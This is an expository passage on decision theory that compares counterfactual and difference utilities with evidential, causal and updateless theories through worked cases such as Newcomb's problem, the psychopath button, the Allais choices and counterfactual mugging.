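(Koch and colleagues also describe a position between Tom's and Ruth's. An agent may care how likely each outcome would have been under each action, but not how the outcomes go together in a single person. Her utility function is then a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome, and this makes it easier to estimate from data.)

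People usually state their preferences in terms of gambles on what they will actually receive. When Koch and colleagues translate counterfactual preferences into those terms, some of the axioms fail. Translating one pair of gambles at a time allows cycles like Vera's. If one instead fixes the whole set of gambles, and the joint probabilities of their results, before any choice, the preferences are always complete and transitive but can violate independence.

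In one example, gamble a pays 1 for certain, b pays 1 with probability 1/2, and c pays 1 with probability 1/4. Otherwise they pay nothing. An agent values a at 1 minus what c would have paid, b at what it pays, and c at a flat 5/8. Her expected values are therefore 3/4 for a, 5/8 for c and 1/2 for b. But a mixture of one-third a and two-thirds c has the same odds as b, so independence requires her to rank b above c, and she ranks it below. If c had paid with probability 3/4, a would have been worth only 1/4 and she would have preferred b to a, even with c unavailable. Whether that is a defect depends on whether she has good reason to care about a gamble she cannot take.

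### Choosing the deadlier gun

Koch and colleagues were responding in particular to *Russian roulette*, where Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) argue that an incoherent rule should be open to a money pump or lead to some other nonsensical recommendation. Gelman and Mikhaeil give an example of a nonsensical recommendation. A player must fire one of two guns at himself. The old gun kills with probability 1/6 and the new one, independently, with probability 1/7. To express "first do no harm", his utility function gives −1 to a switch that kills him when he would have survived the old gun, and +0.5 to a switch that saves him.

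The new gun saves him with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills him with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Switching is worth 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so he should keep the gun that is more likely to kill him.

This is a terrible recommendation, but it doesn't make the player's preferences cyclic. If he had started with the safer gun, he would keep that one too under the same utility function, since switching to the deadlier gun would be worth 0.5 × 5/42 − 6/42 = −1/12. He would keep whichever gun he had, and nobody could extract money from him by offering swaps. The example shows that this utility function is a bad one for Russian roulette.

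Such a preference may be reasonable in other cases. Gelman and Mikhaeil themselves describe two snakebite antidotes, one of which fails in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition and the other in the 1/7 with a different condition. The arithmetic is the same, but switching from the first antidote to the second now sacrifices particular people whom the first would have saved. In an example from Koch and colleagues, a judge can release arrested people or impose cash bail. About 86% would avoid rearrest under bail and 83% if released. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of people and causes it for 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release.

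Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy, already considered for Tom, is to apply the utility function to chances of survival, which recommends the safer gun. But Koch and colleagues show that with two options, under mild conditions, such a rule always recommends the same option as some rule that considers only each option's own chances. The special weight on doing harm, which was the reason for using a counterfactual utility, no longer affects the decision.

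Gelman responded to an earlier version of their paper in a short post on his blog. He does not dispute the theorems, but writes that he doesn't see the appeal of utilities based on counterfactuals and that the decision-theoretic concept of regret has never made sense to him. In effect, he endorses the axiom that Tom violates.

### Counterfactuals in Jeffrey's theory

The results of Koch and colleagues concern what an agent values and leave open how she should respond to the evidence her own act provides. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) uses Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, the standard formal version of EDT, which does answer that question. Jeffrey's theory assigns probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, treats an act as a proposition the agent can make true, and evaluates every proposition the way EDT evaluates acts.

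Jeffrey wanted to include counterfactuals but gave up, and wrote in 1991 that he expected the problem to be unsolvable. Bradley and Stefánsson solve it by enlarging the basic possibilities. Each possibility lists the actual world and the world that would be actual under each of several suppositions. For example, in one possibility a coin lands heads and Bob receives a kidney, but Ann would have received it if the coin had landed tails. A proposition is a set of these lists, so a counterfactual has a probability and a desirability like any other proposition.

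A theorem that Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 then applies. Given some technical conditions, an agent maximises desirability exactly when her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy two further axioms, Averaging and Impartiality. Averaging requires that if X and Y exclude each other, "X or Y" is never better than the better of the two or worse than the worse. Impartiality ties her preferences to her probabilities by requiring that different tests of whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable give the same result.

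Bradley and Stefánsson's choice rule is still Jeffrey's conditional expectation, so there is already an axiomatic theory of an agent who cares about what would have happened and does not choose by causal decision theory. The theory requires only a rule for which worlds could be actual under a given supposition. A causal model could supply that rule in Tom's case, but the theory does not require one.

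#### A fair chance of a kidney

One use of the theory is to make sense of fairness. Suppose a hospital has one kidney, and Ann and Bob have equal need of it and equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright. But if the only possible outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the value of the coin toss is an average of the values of those two outcomes, so it cannot be higher than both. The economist Peter Diamond raised a problem of this kind in 1967.

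On Bradley and Stefánsson's account, it is more desirable for Bob to get the kidney on heads if Ann would have got it on tails than if Bob would have got it either way. For example, we could assign a value of 1 to a transplant and add 0.2 if the patient who doesn't get the kidney had a chance of getting it. The coin toss is then worth 1.2 however it lands, while giving the kidney directly to either patient is worth 1. The extra value need not depend on anyone's feelings, since the patient who dies may never have heard about the coin.

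#### The Allais choices

Regret gives rise to a similar puzzle, first described by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets at random, and people choose first between L1 and L2 and then between L3 and L4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
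| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

People tend to prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. No ordinary utility function u over amounts of money can produce both preferences. The first requires 34 × u(£2,400) to be greater than u(£0) + 33 × u(£2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller.

Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that winning nothing is worse when another option would have guaranteed a prize. Suppose that utility is otherwise proportional to money, and that winning nothing after turning down a sure prize carries a penalty equivalent to £1,000. L1 is worth £2,409 without the penalty but £2,399 with it, so L2, worth £2,400, is preferable. The choice between L3 and its alternative involves no sure prize, so the penalty doesn't apply and L3 is preferable, at £825 to £816.

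Koch and colleagues also explain Allais choices by regret, but they use Bell's formula and a different experiment. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Bell's formula yields this pattern if λ is at least 0.003 and the results of the two gambles are independent.

The assumption of independence matters because Bell's formula cannot produce the Allais pattern in the version with tickets. The formula compares what the drawn ticket pays under each option. Tickets 35–100 pay the same under L1 as under L2, and the same under L3 as under L4, so they give no cause for regret in either choice. On the remaining tickets, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4, so the formula must favour either L1 and L3 or L2 and L4. Bradley and Stefánsson's chooser minds having turned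 down a guarantee, whereas Bell's minds what the other option would have paid, so the two kinds of regret are different counterfactual utilities.

### When desirability reduces to expected utility

The economist Paul Samuelson defended the independence axiom in 1952 by arguing that a coin cannot land both heads and tails, so what would happen on tails should not "contaminate" the value of what happens on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson find two ideas in this argument: ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters, and separability, which requires that the value of what would happen on heads does not depend on what would happen on tails. An agent can have separable preferences without being an ethical actualist. For example, she could be glad that Bob would have got the kidney on tails, and be equally glad of this whoever gets the kidney on heads.

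They then work out what it takes for desirability to reduce to standard expected utility, where an act's value is the desirability of its consequence in each state, weighted by the probability of that state. They assume "centring", which means that if a supposition is true, the world that would be actual under it is the actual one. (The consistency rule for causal models has the same effect.) Given centring, desirability is an expected utility exactly when the agent satisfies two conditions:

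- Prospect actualism: given what is actually the case, it makes no difference to desirability what would have been the case under a supposition that is false.
- Fact–counterfact independence: what is actually the case is no evidence about what would have been the case under a supposition that is false.

An equivalent set of conditions combines separability with a weaker form of actualism and a requirement that the probability of "if S, then Y" does not depend on whether S is true.

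Even Ruth would break fact–counterfact independence. If she knows that a prize is in one of two boxes, opens one and finds it empty, she can be certain that she would have found the prize if she had opened the other. This inference is not irrational, and Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality does not require agents to maximise expected utility.

That seems to conflict with Koch and colleagues' claim that agents like Tom do maximise expected utility, but the difference is mostly in what counts as an outcome. Koch and colleagues include in an outcome everything that would have happened under other actions, so Tom's utility function is an ordinary one on a larger space. Bradley and Stefánsson keep actual and counterfactual consequences separate and apply the term "expected utility" only when the two do not interact. They also apply it to coarsely described consequences, such as "the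 box is empty", which leave out much that the agent cares about. They defend this by arguing that restricting the theory to fully specific consequences would narrow their results without making the independence conditions any more plausible.

### Does redescribing outcomes make every choice rational?

A theory that treats "nothing, after turning down a sure £2,400" as a different outcome from "nothing" may not rule out any pattern of choice. Vera can defend her cycle by saying that A instead of B is a different outcome from A instead of C. With enough redescription, any pattern of choice would maximise some utility function.

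The philosopher John Broome, who also favours writing regret and fairness into outcomes, answers that two outcomes count as different only if some difference between them makes it rational to value them differently. Fairness plausibly meets this test, while the colour of the winning ticket does not. But applying the test requires judging what is worth caring about, which decision theorists usually prefer to leave to the agent.

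Bradley and Stefánsson agree that redescription needs independent principles, but they think a theory should also explain why the coin toss makes its outcome fair, rather than just label one outcome "fair" and another "unfair". They explain the fairness by a pattern of conditionals, in which Bob got the kidney on heads and Ann would have got it on tails. Regret has the same structure, so they do not need a new kind of outcome for each puzzle. They admit that this explanation is partial, since they do not show why such conditionals should have moral value.

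Their axioms also exclude some preferences. Suppose someone prefers the coin toss to a direct gift and to each of the toss's possible outcomes, even when the description of each outcome includes the loser's chance of winning. Her preferences violate averaging, and she cannot fix this by adding the chance to the descriptions, because they already include it.

The axioms that Koch and colleagues use have a similar effect, and they rule out Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy. As Koch and colleagues formalise that remedy, giving a new drug is worth 0.5 if it offers a better chance of survival than the old drug, and 0 otherwise. If everyone in one population would live with the new drug and die with the old, and the reverse is true in a second population, giving the new drug is worth 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. In a mixture of 40% from the first and 60% from the second, the old drug offers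 the better chance, so giving the new one is worth 0. Independence requires the mixture to be better than the second population alone, but the remedy ranks them equally.

These constraints are much weaker if we can observe only choices. Vera's three swaps break none of the axioms, because each swap involves different records. To show that her preferences are inconsistent, we would need to know how she ranks "A, when B was the alternative" against "B, when C was the alternative". We cannot find out by offering her a choice between them, since that would create a new menu with different alternatives. We would have to ask her and take her answer as evidence of what she wants.

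## What does an evidential agent with such preferences do?

Tom's utility function counts only the rescues that mattered. A simpler counterfactual utility takes the value of what the agent gets and subtracts the value of what the baseline action would have brought:

difference utility of a, if K is true = u(Y_K(a)) − u(Y_K(baseline))

Suppose Nina has this utility function, with u in dollars, and chooses by EDT. She faces Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in the open box and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Her baseline is one-boxing.

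| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | 0 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |

One-boxing always scores 0, because it is the baseline. Two-boxing always scores $1,000, because it brings $1,001,000 where one-boxing would have brought $1,000,000, and $1,000 where one-boxing would have brought nothing. Each row has the same number in both columns, so the probability that the box is full doesn't matter. Two-boxing therefore has an evidential value of $1,000 and one-boxing a value of 0, so Nina takes both boxes, as a causal agent would.

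Nina still believes that her choice is evidence. Once she has taken both boxes, she is 99% sure that the closed one is empty, and she expects to leave with $11,000 rather than $990,000. An ordinary evidential agent would see this as terrible news. Nina doesn't mind, because one-boxing would not have put any money in the box. (Choosing a policy before the predictor makes its forecast is a different problem, since that choice could affect what the box holds.)

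Two-boxing also wins if it is the baseline, since its difference utility is then 0 and one-boxing's is −$1,000. But if Nina could also walk away with nothing, and makes that her baseline, she subtracts zero in every case. Her difference utility is then just the money she gets, so she takes the closed box alone. Subtracting a baseline removes the news about the closed box only if the baseline action would have given her what is inside.

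### The psychopath button

To find out whether Nina has become a causal decision theorist, we need a case where an act is evidence about its own effects. Andy Egan published one in 2007. In it, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

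Egan thinks it would be irrational for Paul to press. In *Egan and Agents* (2015), Dohrn reports that his informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly support this verdict.

Egan gives no payoffs, so these numbers are only an illustration. Pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. Paul thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath, but a 90% chance given that he presses.

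CDT value of pressing = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

EDT value of pressing = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89

A causal Paul presses and an evidential Paul refrains. If we give the evidential Paul a difference utility with refraining as the baseline, he still values pressing at −89 and refrains, because refraining is worth 0 whether or not he is a psychopath.

| | Advantage of two-boxing | Advantage of pressing |
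|---|---|---|
| EDT, ordinary utility | −$979,000 | −89 |
| EDT, difference utility | +$1,000 | −89 |
| CDT | +$1,000 | +4.5 |

The agent in the middle row chooses differently from plain EDT about the boxes and from CDT about the button, so it is equivalent to neither. It uses the same choice rule as the first agent but wants something different. Its choice rule differs from the last agent's, and the two would still disagree about the button if they wanted the same thing, because a causal agent makes the same choices with a difference utility as with an ordinary one.

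### The effect of treatment on the treated

A causal agent with a difference utility averages an act's effect relative to the baseline, using weights P(K). Statisticians call this the average treatment effect. An evidential agent uses weights P(K given a) instead, so she maximises the act's expected effect given that she takes it. This is known in statistics as the effect of treatment on the treated, the average effect among those who receive a treatment. It differs from the average treatment effect when those who receive the treatment would respond to it differently from those who don't.

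In the example of Ruth's first beach, diving is the treatment. The crude difference in survival between days when she dives and days when she stays is 0.1. The average effect, which an experimenter would find by making her dive or stay at random, is 0.5. The effect on the treated is 0.9, because a guard is there on only a tenth of the days when she dives of her own accord. The evidential Ruth, the causal Ruth and the evidential Tom respectively placed these three values on diving.

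We can work out the 0.9 from a log and an experiment. If the experimenter held Ruth back every day, the swimmer would live on 50% of days. The log shows that Ruth stays without being held back on half of all days, and that the swimmer lives on 90% of those. On the other half, the survival rate without a dive must therefore be 10%.

The advantage of an act over the baseline for a plain evidential agent is the sum of two terms:

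EDT value of a − EDT value of baseline = effect on the treated + baseline gap

The baseline gap is the sum over K of [P(K given a) − P(K given baseline)] × u(Y_K(baseline)). It measures how much better the baseline action would do in the circumstances that a indicates than in those that the baseline action indicates. On Ruth's beach, the gap is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which reduces the effect on the treated from 0.9 to the crude difference of 0.1. In Newcomb's problem, the gap is (0.01 − 0.99) × $1,000,000 = −$980,000, which outweighs the $1,000 gained by taking both boxes. For Paul's button, the gap is zero.

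A researcher who wants to know whether a treatment works regards the baseline gap as a bias and tries to remove it. Nina's preferences remove it from her decision, whereas an evidential agent without those preferences acts on it.

A difference utility does not change how a causal agent ranks her actions, because she subtracts the same amount from the value of each one, namely the sum over K of P(K) × u(Y_K(baseline)). An evidential agent subtracts the sum over K of P(K given a) × u(Y_K(baseline)), which can vary with the action a and so can change the ranking.

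The argument about causal agents depends on the difference being linear, with losses counting as much as equal gains. Gelman and Mikhaeil's player with two guns gave double weight to deaths he caused, so switching to the safer gun was worth −1/21 to him. With equal weights, switching would be worth 1/42, and he would do it.

Tom's utility function is also non-linear, because it includes the people he saves but not the people he kills. On the beach where some swimmers panic, rescuing was worth 0.3 to the causal Tom and 0.25 to the causal Ruth. If the effort of the swim had a disutility of 0.27, only he would dive.

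### Credences about one's own choice

Under CDT, Paul should press only if he thinks he probably won't. Suppose he has a 4% chance of being a psychopath given that he refrains. His overall credence of 5% that he is a psychopath then implies a credence of about 1% that he will press. The causal value of pressing is 10 − 110 × P(psychopath). This is negative when P(psychopath) is above 1/11, which happens once he is more than about 6% confident that he will press.

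So if Paul starts to follow CDT's advice, the advice changes. CDT recommends refraining as he becomes more confident that he will press, and pressing as he becomes more confident that he will refrain. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, objects that this reversal is predictable. Paul could work out in advance what he would learn from his decision, and a good theory would take that information into account before giving advice.

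Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, replies that Egan misapplies CDT by making agents commit before they have processed all the available information about the effects of their acts. In versions of CDT that include such deliberation, the agent adjusts her credences until they are stable. Paul would end up about 6% confident that he will press, where both options have the same expected utility. As Gallow describes these versions, the agent may then randomise at those odds, or perhaps just pick either option. These versions don't require Paul to press, but they allow it if he may pick either option.

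An evidential agent can also waver if he notices his own inclinations. Dohrn points out that if Paul finds himself inclined to refrain, he has evidence that he is not a psychopath, so pressing looks safer. If he then becomes inclined to press, he has evidence that he is a psychopath.

Some evidentialists hope that such self-knowledge will remove the conflict with CDT altogether. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that whatever makes a rational agent choose as she does must work through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what these are, her act gives her no further evidence about the predictor's forecast. P(K given a) then equals P(K), the baseline gap is zero, and all three agents in the table agree.

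Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reports that Brian Skyrms found a flaw in this argument. Even if we grant Eells's assumptions, Eells's account of deliberation doesn't reliably make the two theories agree. Huttegger drops one of the assumptions and describes models of deliberation in which the theories agree more widely. In his account, they conflict only when the agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

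Gallow is more sceptical. He notes that people may not know their own beliefs and desires, or how these lead to a choice, and that they sometimes choose without thinking. We can still ask whether a choice made without thinking was rational, and the three agents can disagree in such cases.

### When the baseline decides the choice

Nina's baseline did not affect her choice between one-boxing and two-boxing, but in other cases it can determine what she does. In Gallow's version of a well-known puzzle, Death has predicted whether you will go to Aleppo or Damascus, and is waiting in the city he predicted. The chance that he is in the city you go to is 90% if you go to Damascus and 60% if you go to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 and death 0. In a companion case, a fairy godmother has left a cake in the city she predicted, with the same probabilities, and finding the cake is worth 10.

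Gallow does not discuss an agent with a fixed baseline, but his figures show what Nina would do:

| | Going to Aleppo, compared with Damascus | Going to Damascus, compared with Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Death is waiting | −2 | −8 |
| Cake is waiting | +2 | +8 |

If Nina goes to Aleppo, for example, she has a 40% chance of surviving but would have had a 60% chance in Damascus, so the difference is −2. Going to the baseline city scores 0. She therefore goes to whichever city is her baseline when Death is waiting, and to the other city when cake is waiting.

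The result for Paul's button also depends on the baseline. If pressing is the baseline, it scores 0 and refraining scores 0.96 × (−10) + 0.04 × 100 = −5.6, so the evidential Paul presses. EDT does not require refraining to be the baseline, though it is a natural choice because it leaves things as they are.

Gallow avoids the problem by comparing the two acts with each other. He asks how much A would improve on B, given that the agent chooses A, and how much B would improve on A, given that she chooses B. She should choose the act with the higher figure. By this rule, she should go to Aleppo to avoid Death and to Damascus to find the cake. She should also take both boxes (+$1,000 against −$1,000), and Paul should not press (−5.6 against −89).

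Gallow argues that an act can bring two kinds of good news. It can indicate that the world is already good in ways the agent doesn't control, or that the act will make things better. He thinks EDT goes wrong by counting the first kind and CDT by ignoring the second. The baseline gap is news of the first kind, and the effect on the treated is news of the second. But Gallow builds this distinction into the choice rule, so his agent need only care about money or survival, whereas Nina cares about the difference her act makes.

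With two options, Gallow's rule gives the same verdict as CDT would if the agent thought both choices equally likely. In CDT, the causal advantage of A over B is an average of A's advantage given A and its advantage given B, weighted by the agent's credences that she will choose A and B. Gallow's rule uses the same average but weights the two equally.

Dohrn reaches a similar result by amending EDT. He considers features that an agent's acts indicate but cannot affect, and asks whether EDT would mislead her if the feature were present and if it were absent. In an example he takes from Huw Price, Coco loves chocolate, but his eating it is a sign, though not a cause, of an approaching migraine. EDT favours abstaining, because abstaining suggests that no migraine is coming. But Coco's choice doesn't affect whether he gets a migraine, so EDT misleads him whether or not one is coming. If Paul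 is a psychopath, by contrast, EDT correctly treats pressing as fatal to him and refraining as safe.

When EDT would mislead the agent, Dohrn tells her to use "fictive credences", which give the feature the same probability whatever she does. His default is the average of her conditional probabilities. Paul's are 0.9 and 0.04, so he uses 0.47, which makes pressing worth −41.7. This is the same as CDT's calculation for someone who is 50% confident that he will press. Dohrn also allows Paul to use a figure closer to 0.9, because underestimating the danger could be fatal.

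An agent who applies Dohrn's rule has to know which features her acts can't affect, so she uses causal information to choose. Nina needs causal information only to work out what she values.

### More than two options

In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013), Wedgwood also tries to handle Egan's cases while staying as close as possible to CDT. According to Gallow, Wedgwood's theory agrees with pairwise comparison when there are two options and the benchmark is an average. David Barnett applies pairwise comparison to larger menus too, and accepts that it can produce cycles.

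In Gallow's example of a cycle, an agent chooses one of three boxes, P, Q and R. A predictor that is 80% reliable has put $50 in R if it expected P, $100 in Q if it expected R, and $150 in P if it expected Q. Pairwise comparison favours P over Q by 115, Q over R by 80 and R over P by 15. Gallow considers cyclic preferences irrational, so he tells the agent to drop the weakest of these comparisons, R over P, and act on the other two, which puts P first, Q second and R third. He adapts this procedure from a voting method devised by Nicolaus Tideman.

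Nina's preferences never cycle, because her fixed baseline gives each box a single value. On Gallow's figures, she takes P if her baseline is P or Q, and Q if her baseline is R.

Gallow accepts that his rule will occasionally recommend an act that does worse than some alternative whatever the predictor has done. For example, suppose $100 is in whichever of two boxes the predictor expected you not to point to. The predictor is always right if you point with your left hand, but only half the time if you point with your right, and using your right hand costs a tiny fee. Whichever box you point to, and whatever the prediction was, you get slightly more by using your left hand. Gallow's rule still recommends using your right hand and taking an even chance of $100. If Nina's baseline is to point to the white box with her left hand, she does that and gets nothing.

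### Causing a result and making a difference to it

Gallow argues that Hedden's "counterfactual decision theory" is the most popular version of CDT, though its name might make it seem closer to Nina's way of thinking because it refers to what would have happened. Hedden's preferred rule is the one that Stalnaker suggested to Lewis. With the credences above, an agent who follows it takes both boxes and presses the button.

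Hedden's reasons for wanting a new name help to clarify what Nina and Tom want. In one of his cases, you want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will deflect the first rock and break the window instead, but throwing it would take some effort. On every version of CDT, you should not throw. Hedden objects that this departs from the idea that agents should do what is likely to cause good results, since your throw would cause the window to break.

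Gallow replies that CDT is about influence, not about which event causes which. Your throw would cause the breakage, and you would be responsible for it, but you have no influence over whether the window breaks.

A causal decision node captures influence in this sense. If we set the action to "don't throw", the window still breaks, so throwing has a difference utility of 0 minus the effort, and Nina doesn't throw. Someone who wanted to be the person who broke the window would throw. Similarly, when a lifeguard is a few strokes behind, Tom can cause a rescue without making the difference he cares about.

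Hedden also objects that a theory based on effects will ignore the value of an act in itself, because no act causes itself. He imagines someone who enjoys walking and whose walk won't affect whether dinner ends with cake or jello. Gallow answers that CDT assigns utilities to combinations of an act and a state. If a walk with cake is worth 4, either pleasure alone is worth 2, and cake and jello are equally likely, then walking is worth 3 and staying in is worth 1. Difference utilities also handle this case, as long as u covers the act as well as its results.

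Hedden's remaining objection involves two bets on whether the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together entail that you take bet A. If they do, A wins $1 and B wins $10. If they don't, A loses $10 and B loses $1. For someone who is nearly certain that the laws are deterministic, taking A is almost sure to win $1, and taking B is sure to lose $1. But according to Gallow, Lewis would say that if you had taken A instead of B, you would have done so through a small violation of the actual laws, so the entailment would have failed and A would have lost $10.

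On this view, A improves on B by $2 given that you take A, and B improves on A by $9 given that you take B. Nina takes whichever act is not her baseline. An agent following Gallow's rule, which compares each act with the other, would choose B and a certain loss. Gallow may avoid this result because he does not share Lewis's view of what would have happened.

### When it is best to do nothing

Evidentialists can often reach the same verdict as CDT by conditioning on whatever connects an act with a state, such as the gene in the smoking case. In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Ergo, 2022), Vassend argues that this method cannot reproduce some ordinary causal reasoning. Sometimes the best act is clearly one that won't influence the outcome the agent cares about. But according to Vassend, an act is never optimal under EDT if the agent doesn't think it influences the outcome.

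For example, suppose that 80% of patients recover if a doctor does nothing, that 50% recover if she gives them a certain drug, and that she gives it to one patient in ten, whatever their condition. Overall, 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% recover. Doing nothing is best, and we would normally say that it has no influence on the patient. But learning that she does nothing raises the probability of recovery from 77% to 80%. So if an act influences an outcome whenever it changes the outcome's probability, doing nothing is an influence.

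The same is true in any such case. The overall probability of recovery is an average of its probabilities given each act, so the best act can leave it unchanged only if all the acts are equally good. Conditioning on a gene doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies separately to patients with the gene and those without it.

The evidential doctor still withholds the drug. Vassend objects to her reasons, since he thinks a complete theory should identify which acts are more rational than others and explain why. He adds that people often lack precise probabilities and have to rely on causal inferences, such as that a drug will do only harm.

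A difference utility helps with this problem. If doing nothing is the baseline, it is worth exactly 0 and giving the drug is worth −0.3. The doctor can then recognise that doing nothing has no effect and is also the best option, while still choosing by EDT. She can reach the same conclusion without exact probabilities if she knows that the drug never helps anyone and harms some of those who take it.

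However, the value of 0 comes from her choice of baseline. If giving the drug were the baseline, doing nothing would be worth +0.3 and would count as an influence again. Besides, most doctors just want their patients to recover, and it would be odd to change what they want in order to improve their reasoning. Vassend could add that the doctor's utility function relies on a causal model, which supports his claim that rational decisions require causal information. He warns that if evidentialists can justify their probabilities in any way they like, nothing will separate EDT from CDT, and one could say the same about utilities. An evidential agent can imitate any causal agent if its utility function includes enough causal information, but subtracting a fixed baseline is not enough, as Paul's button shows.

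## What changes when the agent chooses a policy instead of an act?

Nina took both boxes because taking only the closed box would not have put any money in it. But the predictor based its forecast on what kind of agent she was, and the kind who takes only the closed box would have found a million dollars there. Some decision theorists conclude that an agent should choose a policy, which assigns an action to every observation she might make, and then follow it.

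Under updateless decision theory (UDT), as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines it, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior beliefs. She keeps judging by those beliefs even after she has observed something. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed a close relative, FDT. An FDT agent regards her choice as the output of an algorithm and asks which output would be best, given that the same algorithm may also run elsewhere, for example in a predictor's simulation of her.

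### Separate nodes for the act and the rule behind it

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare these theories using a single kind of diagram. An ordinary causal graph has one node for the agent's decision. A mechanised causal graph adds a node for the decision rule, which fixes how the decision depends on what the agent observes. Other variables get "mechanism" nodes of the same sort. This is the graph for Newcomb's problem, without the mechanism for utility:

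```
Decision rule ────► Prediction mechanism
      │                      │
      ▼                      ▼
  Decision               Prediction
      │                      │
      └─────► Utility ◄──────┘
```

An EDT agent conditions on the decision. One-boxing is evidence about her rule, and therefore about the prediction mechanism and the prediction, so she expects a full box if she one-boxes. A CDT agent intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule, so she learns nothing about the prediction. An FDT agent intervenes on the rule itself, which changes both the decision and the prediction, so she takes one box.

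In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box exactly when it expects that the agent would take only that box if they saw it full. EDT and CDT agents take both boxes because they can see what is inside. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they expect about $11,000. An agent who follows the rule "take one box if it is full, and both if it is empty" expects $990,010.

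To get the larger sum, an agent has to choose among rules and also stop conditioning on what she sees. If she compares rules but takes the full box as given, two-boxing still looks $1,000 better.

MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by whether they condition on observations ("updateful") or not ("updateless"), and by whether they are evidential, causal or functional. The second distinction matters when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Intervening on one player's rule leaves the twin's rule unchanged if it means altering what one physical machine does, but changes both rules if it means altering what the shared source code computes. Functional theories use the second, "logical" notion of causation.

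| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

### Choosing rules while comparing acts

Because the act and the rule have separate nodes, an agent can intervene on one to choose and on the other to define what she wants. Suppose Nina becomes updateless but keeps her difference utility, with one-boxing as the baseline. She now chooses by intervening on her decision rule, so she recognises that a two-boxing rule will lead the predictor to leave the closed box empty. But her utility function is still defined by an intervention on the act alone, which holds the contents of the box fixed and determines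 what she would have got by leaving the $1,000 behind.

| | Rule: take one box | Rule: take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Difference utility, baseline set at the decision | 0 | +$1,000 |
| Difference utility, baseline set at the rule | 0 | −$979,000 |

The updateless Nina still takes both boxes, although she knows that her policy costs her a fortune.

In the bottom row, the utility function asks what would have happened if she had had a one-boxing rule all along. The copy of the predictor then responds to the copy of the rule, so the million reappears in the standard of comparison and she prefers to take one box. (One proposal for a stop button on AI systems also intervenes on policies.)

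In the formula that separates weights from values, choosing a policy changes the weights, because the probability of K can now depend on the policy, but does not change v(a, K). A difference utility can therefore change what a causal agent does, which it could not do when she ranked acts. An updateless causal agent subtracts different amounts from different policies, so she takes one box if she values money and both boxes if she has Nina's utility function.

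Choosing a policy can also remove evidence that an act would provide. On Ruth's beach, an evidential Tom valued diving at 0.9 because his diving was a sign that no guard was there. If he instead conditions on having the rule "always dive", diving is worth 0.5, as it was for the causal Tom. The guard's presence influences individual dives but not which rule Tom has, so having the rule is no evidence about the guard. In Paul's case, psychopathy may shape the rule itself. Learning that he has a rule of pressing the button would then be as alarming as learning that he presses it, and an updateless evidential Paul would still refrain.

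### Paying for money that never comes

Newcomb's predictor at least offers the agent something to take. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), an honest and accurate predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, provided it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega has explained all this and is now asking for the $100.

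She gains nothing by paying. She learned of the game too late to sign a contract binding her to pay, and she will never meet Omega again. If she cares only about the money she actually gets, both CDT and EDT recommend refusing, since both evaluate her options given that the coin landed tails.

An updateless agent evaluates the policy of paying by her beliefs from before the toss:

value of paying = 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

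A policy of refusing is worth 0, so she hands over the $100.

Someone might also pay because she cares about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. Suppose an evidential agent accepts that it landed tails and chooses only her present act. Her utility is the money she gets plus w times the money she would have got on heads. Her paying is evidence that Omega would have predicted it, so paying is worth −$100 + w × $10,000. If she gives the counterfactual money full weight, w is 1 and paying is worth $9,900.

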